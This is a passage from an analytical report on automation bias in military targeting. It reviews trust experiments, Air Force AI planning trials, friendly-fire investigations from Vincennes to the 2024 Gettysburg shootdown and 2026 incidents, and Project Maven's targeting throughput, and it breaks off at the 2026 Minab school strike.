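Telling people that a system has passed extensive tests has a modest effect on most of them. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that it raised the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice by less than two percentage points. People with below-average trust in AI mostly ignored the statement, while those with more trust were noticeably more likely to follow the "tested" algorithm.

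Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well the adviser had reportedly been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it wasn't, while the civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The exact rates are doubtful, because Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates about twice as high elsewhere in the paper, but the contrast between the groups is clear. They call the cadets better calibrated, which is fair in the sense that the cadets responded to relevant information. But the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a false claim about reliability. Officers who take test reports seriously need those reports to be accurate and to cover the conditions in which they will use the system.

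Small changes in wording may also affect how much people trust a machine's label. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, software helped people label targets as friendly or enemy. One version reported what it "thinks" the label should be, and another reported that it had "marked" the target. People expressed the most distrust towards the "thinks" version. The researchers suggest that participants may have accepted "marked" without question, whereas "thinks" prompted them to ask why. If so, a display that presents its label as an opinion might encourage more checking, though it could also lead operators to reject more correct labels.

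People can also learn from experience how much to trust a machine, provided they find out whether it was right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a common design in which participants sort items as faulty or sound, see a machine's classification, decide and then learn the correct answer. In such experiments, people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones.

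But that trust makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has checked 200 labels and found every one correct has learned that checking rarely finds an error, and may not look closely at the 201st. The experiments with random advice can't measure this effect, because the advice was wrong half the time, while a fielded classifier might be wrong once in 20 or once in 100. Those experiments probably do show how people treat a machine they have just started using.

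### Does time pressure make people rely on machines more?

Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rice and colleagues (2008) found more reliance under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less. The usual expectation is that reliance increases, because people have less time to check the machine's answer. Mary Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgent settings can make this worse.

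Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment supports parts of both findings. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and, two weeks later, repeated the task while shown an AI's estimates. Each time, they did half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

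The difference between frequency and severity is easier to follow with numbers. One common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist working alone estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the pathologist settles on 58, it is 0.9. The pathologist moves towards the AI's estimate both times, but an AI error does more damage in the second case. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more when time was short. This result may not carry over to a confirmation step, because an operator who can only approve or reject a "hostile" label can't move part of the way towards it.

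Experts with longer careers, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. As in the aircraft survey, people who had reason to trust their own judgement deferred less often.

The conflicting results could both be right. A deadline leaves people less time to check the machine's answer, which should make them rely on it more, especially when the label is already on the screen and approving it is the quickest thing to do, as in a confirmation step. But a deadline also leaves less time to take in the advice, so people who have already formed an impression may simply act on that impression, especially when the advice arrives late or takes effort to read. This is only a conjecture, and testing it would require varying the deadline and the order of advice separately.

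The military experiments don't establish whether time pressure makes people rely more on machine advice. In the aircraft survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came second and hid features completely, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the time limit. In Chen and Terrence's simulator, gunners who rated their attention as poor seemed to lean more on the aid that missed targets as the robot task got harder, while the others didn't. The groups were too small for a statistically significant result, and the harder task tested workload, which is not quite the same as time pressure.

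The dispute hardly matters when a crew has under two seconds to respond to a fast missile, because they can only follow the label or ignore it. It matters more when they have ten seconds or a minute, because they could use the time to check or approve at once.

### What happens when nobody can die

None of these participants could kill anyone or be killed, and it isn't clear how real danger would change their behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make operators more willing to overrule a machine. Fear and overload could instead make them less able to question it. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously, but the researchers describe the task as not particularly stressful and unlike any real military procedure.

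Participants in these experiments also had no commander. An officer may find it easier to defend approving a wrong label than overruling the system and letting an attacker through. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators would then approve wrong labels because they were following orders, and a survey of individual volunteers would not detect this.

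Half of the approaching figures in the checkpoint simulation were enemies, and a new figure appeared within seconds, whereas an air-defence crew may watch friendly and civilian traffic for weeks before a real attack. Soldiers who expect half of the figures to be hostile will probably shoot more readily than a crew that has never seen an attacker, so the 31 per cent error rate for friendly figures is weak evidence of how often crews fire on friendly aircraft.

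Differences between conditions are more likely to carry over to real gunners than the rates themselves. They would plausibly also spot fewer civilians when software cues only enemies, but there is no good reason to expect them to spot exactly 36 per cent.

### The US Air Force trials of 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has run more realistic trials with serving personnel, though mostly to test how quickly software can produce plans. In June 2025, one trial came close to measuring human judgement against machine advice. Targeting teams at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada worked alongside an application built on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software. The teams made their own decisions without relying on the application, and observers compared these with its recommendations. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, reports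 that the differences showed the value of human intuition, experience and situational awareness. But the article gives no figures for how often the two differed or which was right, so readers cannot check that conclusion.

A separate series, DASH, tests software that proposes ways to attack a target or solve a similar problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second round, in summer 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

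Even if 90 per cent of the solutions were good, 600 out of 6,000 would be bad. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours to review an hour's output. Commanders would look at only a few of the 300 or so options for each problem, so the software's ranking would determine most of what they saw.

The mistakes were also easy to miss. A general quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* called them subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. To catch that mistake, an operator has to know both the weather and the sensor's limits, and think to compare them. The general said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this measured view with the enthusiasm of the official press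 release.

In the third round, in September 2025, the software tools took less than a minute to generate plans, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The software's lead might be smaller on familiar problems or against the best planners, but those choices alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points.

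The Air Force has published less since then. After an experiment in May 2026 that combined several tools, the programme's director told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions and that analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operator workload but gives no accuracy figures.

These results are good evidence that software can plan faster than people and, at least on some problems, better. But planning an attack is a different task from identifying a target, and the published figures compare people with software, so they don't show how often an operator would approve the software's bad plans or reject its good ones.

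The Air Force could measure this in the same exercises by planting wrong recommendations among the tool's own and counting how many the operators caught. This would save a great deal of time, because researchers would need about 100 errors to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, and a tool that was right 97 per cent of the time would have to make more than 3,000 recommendations to produce that many. The planted errors would have to be rare and as subtle as the tool's own, because operators who expected one in every third recommendation would check far more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

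## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

Air-defence crews have acted on machine identifications in combat for about four decades. Officials usually investigate when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft. Air-defence systems record much of their data, so investigators can often compare what was on the screen with what the crew believed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US investigation, which checked the crew's testimony against the ship's data tapes.

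The tapes showed that the Airbus sent a civilian IFF code and climbed steadily from take-off. It was climbing through about 3,700 metres at 380 knots when the ship fired, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending through about 2,400 metres at roughly 450 knots, as an attacking fighter might. One operator had also reported a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and had picked up another aircraft's reply from there.

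Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had held their fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

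Fogarty found that the track began as "unknown, assumed enemy" under the Vincennes's standing rules, but that crew members called it an F-14 and data from Aegis contradicted them. These findings make it hard to accept the incident as a case of too much trust in a computer, which is how writers on military robots often cite it. P. W. Singer, for example, argues in *Wired for War* (2009) that nobody in the command crew would challenge Aegis.

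The display design probably made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small console and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School adds another possible cause. The system had changed the Airbus's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen readings from that aircraft instead of the Airbus.

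The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing the gun battle. At least one person in the command centre said that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was following the same track and correctly judged that it was no threat.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

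Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake in the 2003 Iraq war. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw what appeared to be a missile heading straight for them, got no reply to their IFF query, and fired, killing both airmen.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little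 time spent on false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the track was false, and interference between Patriot radars may have created it. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system was set to engage automatically and fired as soon as they were ready. If that account is right, nobody confirmed the target, and the people involved had misunderstood which setting the system was in.

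The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF performance, weak links between air-defence units and the Army's largely automatic operation of Patriot, which relied on crews who had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation can be fatal, but it was poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, wrote that tests before the war had revealed the misclassification problem. The Army therefore had reason to doubt the software even as it encouraged crews to trust it.

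### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Its crew mistook both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was protecting. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that Gettysburg had one of the most modern Aegis systems in service, with far better sensors and networking than Vincennes, and that a refuelling flight is slow and predictable. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

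Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier's group only three days before the shootdown. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had operated with the group on seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen. That strike took place a few hours before the shootdown, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected.

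The crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were in the air. Marine Corps Times reports that the air-defence briefing for the night had not been fully approved and did not reach every unit. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who believed that would conclude that a new track was not a friendly jet.

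Equipment that could have corrected this belief was failing. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew therefore probably had little track history to show where the jets had come from, and the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

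The IFF fault was the most dangerous because the people on watch did not know about it. For weeks the ship's IFF had intermittently shown out-of-date replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies to the right tracks. If the ship loses a friendly jet's reply, the jet looks the same on the screen as a missile, which never sends one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose nine in ten approaching tracks are friendly jets and one in ten is a missile. Missiles never reply, and 2 per cent of friendly jets fail to reply when the ship's equipment is working. The chance that a silent track is a missile is then 85 per cent. If the ship is losing half the replies it should receive, 51 per cent of friendly jets will seem silent, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will still treat silence as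 strong evidence of a missile.

Gettysburg fired its two missiles at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and turn towards them, and ejected before it hit. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where a cruise missile was supposed to be, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The crew of the second jet had seen the first jet explode before Gettysburg fired at them. They accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.

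The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, and the ship had fired both missiles well before then. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, but the pilots say its motor burned out and it missed. Both accounts could be true, since this type of missile needs the ship's radar to illuminate the target in the final seconds. If the ship did stop it, someone on board recognised the mistake in time to save two people.

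Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. According to the Associated Press, the report largely blamed the sailors in the command centre for being poorly trained and relying too much on technology. The technology had been failing for weeks, and the sailors' mistake was to assume that it was working. Sailors who had not heard about the IFF fault had less contrary evidence than the investigators did, so some may not have shown automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it.

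The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, which gives the impression that only people failed, not equipment. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

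The Navy relieved the captain a month after the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". His acceptance of some blame seems fair to the crew, because operators can hardly question equipment that everyone above them believes works properly.

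### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about the American losses of 2026. On 2 March, the third day of the US war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced an investigation the same day. In its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a term that could mean a missile battery or a fighter.

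An early report, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, cited people familiar with the matter who thought at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the US F-15s. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, described a single pilot launching three missiles. By May, Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 without qualification.

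The investigation appears to have produced no public findings since then. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's March report that friendly fire had destroyed the three jets, and did not identify the shooter or the cause.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the shootdown was "perplexing". A pilot on an air-defence mission should first send an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at the aircraft. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' IFF was on. The former pilot thought the shots were probably heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. Such missiles generally have a short range, and it was about seven in the morning, so the Kuwaiti pilot may have been able to see the jets.

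There is no public evidence that software misidentified the three jets. A faulty IFF check, a wrong report from a ground radar or a visual mistake could each fit the known facts. The pilot might also have misidentified one jet and applied the same identification to the rest of the formation, which would explain all three losses, but that is a guess.

Kuwait's forces were operating a day after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the drone evaded US defences, and that officers had told the Associated Press the site was known to lack protection against drones. Defenders tend to lower their threshold for firing after a real attacker gets through, and the attack on Stark may have had this effect on the crew of Vincennes.

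### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported the next day that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter was responsible. CENTCOM said on 6 December that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

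"Incorrect targeting" is the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire. Its chief spokesman said the same day that the department would use the phrase from then on for any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The term could describe a pilot's mistake in identifying an aircraft as well as a software error, so it does not necessarily mean that a targeting system was at fault.

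The only detailed explanation so far is thinly sourced. AiF's *NYT*, a Russian summary of a New York Times report, relays an anonymous source's suggestion that a second F-16 was aiming at an Iranian missile and locked on to the American jet by mistake. If so, the pilot may have identified the intended target correctly, and the weapon or radar may have followed the wrong object. A better classifier might not have prevented that. More careful confirmation might not have either, if the weapon or radar switched to the wrong object after the pilot had confirmed the target.

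### What the cases have in common

| Case | Information from the system | What went wrong | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Civilian IFF code and a steady climb | Crew reported a descending F-14 | 3 min 40 s |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | False missile label, no IFF reply | Crew accepted the label | About 1 min |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Launchers made ready in automatic mode, by Scharre's account | Unclear |
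| Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" tag, faulty IFF | Crew took jets for cruise missiles | Unclear |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unclear | Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired on allies | Unclear |
| F-16, 2026 | Unclear | Another US aircraft targeted it | Unclear |

No single rule about trusting machines would have prevented all of these shootdowns. The crew of Vincennes would have done better to rely on the recorded data, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to doubt the label its system gave the aircraft. Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of their instruments were working. Teaching naval crews to distrust their displays in response to the Patriot accidents could make another mistake like the one on Vincennes more likely.

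Lack of time explains less about these mistakes than one might expect. Where the time is known, the crews had much longer than the 12 to 20 seconds that viewers needed to take in a motorway scene. ARI's proposed five-second minimum would have made no difference in the Vincennes or Tornado cases. A longer delay might have helped, at least in the Tornado case, because the aircraft's track would probably have looked less like a missile's once it turned. But the crew that fired thought a missile was coming straight at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

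The aircraft's course was also misleading in several cases. The Tornado was flying home past the battery that shot it down, the Super Hornets were returning to the carrier that Gettysburg was defending, and the Airbus's ordinary route took it towards Vincennes. Attackers and returning friendly aircraft both head towards a defended base, so course alone can't distinguish them.

In both naval cases, someone outside the firing decision understood the situation better than the captain making it. The captain of the Sides judged the Airbus harmless, and the lawyer on the Truman noticed friendly symbols in the same minute that Gettysburg fired its first missile. A second person can therefore help a great deal even when both look at much the same data, but only if the warning reaches the decision-maker in time and in a form they will take seriously.

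### What accident reports leave out

These cases are a biased sample. Shooting down a friendly jet or an airliner leads to an inquiry, but a correct engagement usually gets only a brief public mention. The public seldom hears about cases where a crew rejected a wrong label and did not fire.

Investigations of mistaken shootdowns cover only the errors that operators failed to catch, which makes human checking look worse than it is. Imagine that software wrongly labels 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile and that operators reject 980 of those labels. The other 20 aircraft are shot down, and every inquiry finds that a person approved a false label. Now imagine software that makes only 20 such errors and operators who approve all of them. The inquiries would read much the same, although the first operators caught 98 per cent of the errors and the second caught none. The value of a confirmation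 step depends on this catch rate, which can't be calculated from accident reports.

The bias also affects the search for causes. Suppose crews expected an attack in 90% of accidents. If they also expected an attack in 90% of correct engagements, that expectation wouldn't distinguish accidents from correct engagements. If the figure for correct engagements was only 30%, the odds of an engagement being an accident would be 21 times as high when the crew expected an attack. Investigators rarely study correct engagements, so they can't tell which is true. The same problem affects the similarities between the cases above, since crews who shoot down real missiles are also often tense, short of information and looking at something heading towards them.

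The error rate depends on what one counts. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official who said that the Truman's group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones during the attack. If that count is complete, two of the six targets the group fired on were friendly. But Marine Corps Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy since October 2023, so the share of mistaken engagements over the whole campaign was probably far lower. Mistaken engagements would be a tiny share of all the friendly flights that American ships tracked in those months.

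Near misses could provide much more evidence. The public knows about the third Super Hornet only because investigators were already studying the other two. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, a US official told CNN that near-fratricide incidents "have been common" in the Strait of Hormuz because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles and find it hard to identify what is around them. The official gave no number. If there were 50 such incidents for every aircraft lost, investigators could study them to learn what made crews hold fire, which an inquiry into a loss can't show.

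Hindsight is also a problem. Investigators know from the start that the aircraft was friendly, so they easily notice the clues that pointed that way, while the crew had to pick them out from dozens of other tracks and messages. The military also investigates itself and decides how much to publish. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report, along with the names of those responsible and any punishments.

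The inquiries are still useful, because one well-documented accident can prove that a particular failure is possible. The Vincennes tapes are also better evidence of what a crew did with correct data under fire than any laboratory experiment. To find out how often such failures happen, a military would also need to sample ordinary engagements, including those in which operators rejected a label. Civil aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, partly by protecting the people who make them. A navy could start with the recordings its ships already make. It could check a random sample of tracks against flight records and count how often the crew and the software were each right.

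## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Most of the crews who shot down friendly aircraft thought they were under attack. Since 2017, the Pentagon's Project Maven has also used AI to help choose targets, mostly on the ground, for US attacks. Attackers can usually spend longer on each target than a ship's crew facing a missile, but they may have hundreds or thousands to get through in a day.

### From sensor feed to strike order

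The programme's main product is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, compares it to Google Earth for war. Its map marks objects with white dots and gives details such as their coordinates, their elevation and whether they are friendly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, staff had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

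CSIS describes what a user sees in the Pentagon's demonstrations, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds that the software sends each request up the chain of command. Together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence.

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around a possible target in a video or satellite picture | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Selection | Shows the object on the map with other data about the area | Chooses it as a target |
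| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available forces by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Approval | Passes the request to the commander | Approves or refuses |
| Strike | Transmits the order and stores damage reports | Orders the strike and watches the result |

People therefore approve a target several times before anyone fires. This may be safer than the single confirmation step of an air-defence console, but how much safer depends on whether each person checks the target independently. If three reviewers each caught half of the wrong targets independently, one wrong target in eight would get through. If the second and third trusted the first, half would get through, although the record would still show three approvals.

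The table describes a target that a sensor has just picked up. Fixed sites such as bases and headquarters can instead come from an intelligence database that already classifies them, and computer vision may not be used to identify them.

Maven also contains large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran campaign. According to Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), the language models speed up the work that leads from a detection to a decision, but do not find targets in pictures.

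### Early tests and later claims

The Pentagon sent Maven's first software to Somalia at the end of 2017, but special forces found it useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. They later found some uses for it. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

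Some early models couldn't make the most important distinctions. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft once reduced its labels to two, "people" and "vehicles", because finer categories were too hard to tell apart. Experienced drone screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, sometimes when it was only a few pixels in the image.

Maven's software had improved by the time the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was testing it for artillery, but it was still less accurate than human analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts. An officer in the same unit said he could approve 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it.

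CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since then, which is very plausible given how fast computer vision has advanced. But no later accuracy figure comparable with the 60 per cent seems to be public. Nearly all the newer numbers measure speed, volume or staffing. According to Probasco, for instance, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

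The first heavy use came in 2022, when the 18th Airborne Corps helped Ukraine find Russian forces. The models could not yet handle snow or Russian tanks, so the companies retrained them, sometimes overnight. Kraus reports that the corps passed 70 targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest. In one case Manson describes, Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

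The claimed capacity has since grown far beyond that. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models. The official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000.

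### Seconds of attention per target

An officer approving 30 targets an hour has 120 seconds for each, and one approving 80 has 45 seconds. The table gives the time per target at other rates, assuming that approvers work without a break and that each target needs one approval.

| Rate | Origin of the figure | One approver | Twenty approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | One officer without AI | 120 seconds | 40 minutes |
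| 80 an hour | The same officer with AI | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 267 a day | Busiest day of support to Ukraine | 5.4 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 a day | Claimed capacity with computer vision | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Claimed capacity with language models | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | Army goal reported by Probasco | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The time available for each target depends as much on the number of approvers as on the number of targets. At 5,000 targets a day, a single approver would have about 17 seconds for each, roughly as long as people needed to take in a motorway scene. Twenty approvers working at once would have nearly six minutes each per target, but keeping twenty on duty around the clock would take about sixty people on eight-hour shifts. If the military had only twenty in total, each target would get less than two minutes. Nobody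 outside the military knows how many people approve targets in a large campaign.

It is also doubtful that 5,000 targets a day ever means 5,000 approvals. Manson writes that the United States can "hit" the targets, whereas GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), reporting on her work, says that the system can "process" them. Processing could mean detecting an object, fixing its position, checking it against other data or matching it with a weapon. Analysts may discard many processed targets before a commander sees them. A commander may also approve 50 targets with one signature, while a single difficult target may be reviewed by an analyst, a lawyer and several officers. Nobody has measured how long approvers take, so the 17 seconds is a warning about what could happen if staffing doesn't keep up.

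The number of strikes in Iran was well below the claimed capacity. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, one person working without a break could have spent about four minutes on each. However, people also spend time on targets they reject, which strike counts don't include.

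An average review time can conceal very uneven attention. If one approver handles 5,000 targets in a day and passes 4,500 obvious ones in five seconds each, about two minutes remain for each of the other 500. That may be a sensible way to divide the time, but only if the approver can tell which targets are obvious, and an old database error can look like an obvious case.

GZERO Media recounts Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first and then came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. The story shows that a trained officer can fall into this habit, but not that he accepted anything wrong. Quick acceptance would be reasonable if the screen showed a column of tanks on an open road. His clicks may also have confirmed only the label, with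 further approvals to come, but then the next person in the chain would have received targets that a human appeared to have checked.

Faster software can speed up targeting without reducing the thought given to each target. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an analyst spent 108 seconds of each hour on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could study one target for the full hour, or 33 targets for 108 seconds each. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which is true if commanders don't use all the saved time to add targets.

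Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, they spent about five minutes on each target. In 2003, working 40 hours a week, the planners would have spent at least 50 hours on each. Sankar was praising his own company's product, and much of the old work was probably clerical, but some of those 50 hours very likely went into checking.

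### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some other counts of the dead are closer to 200.

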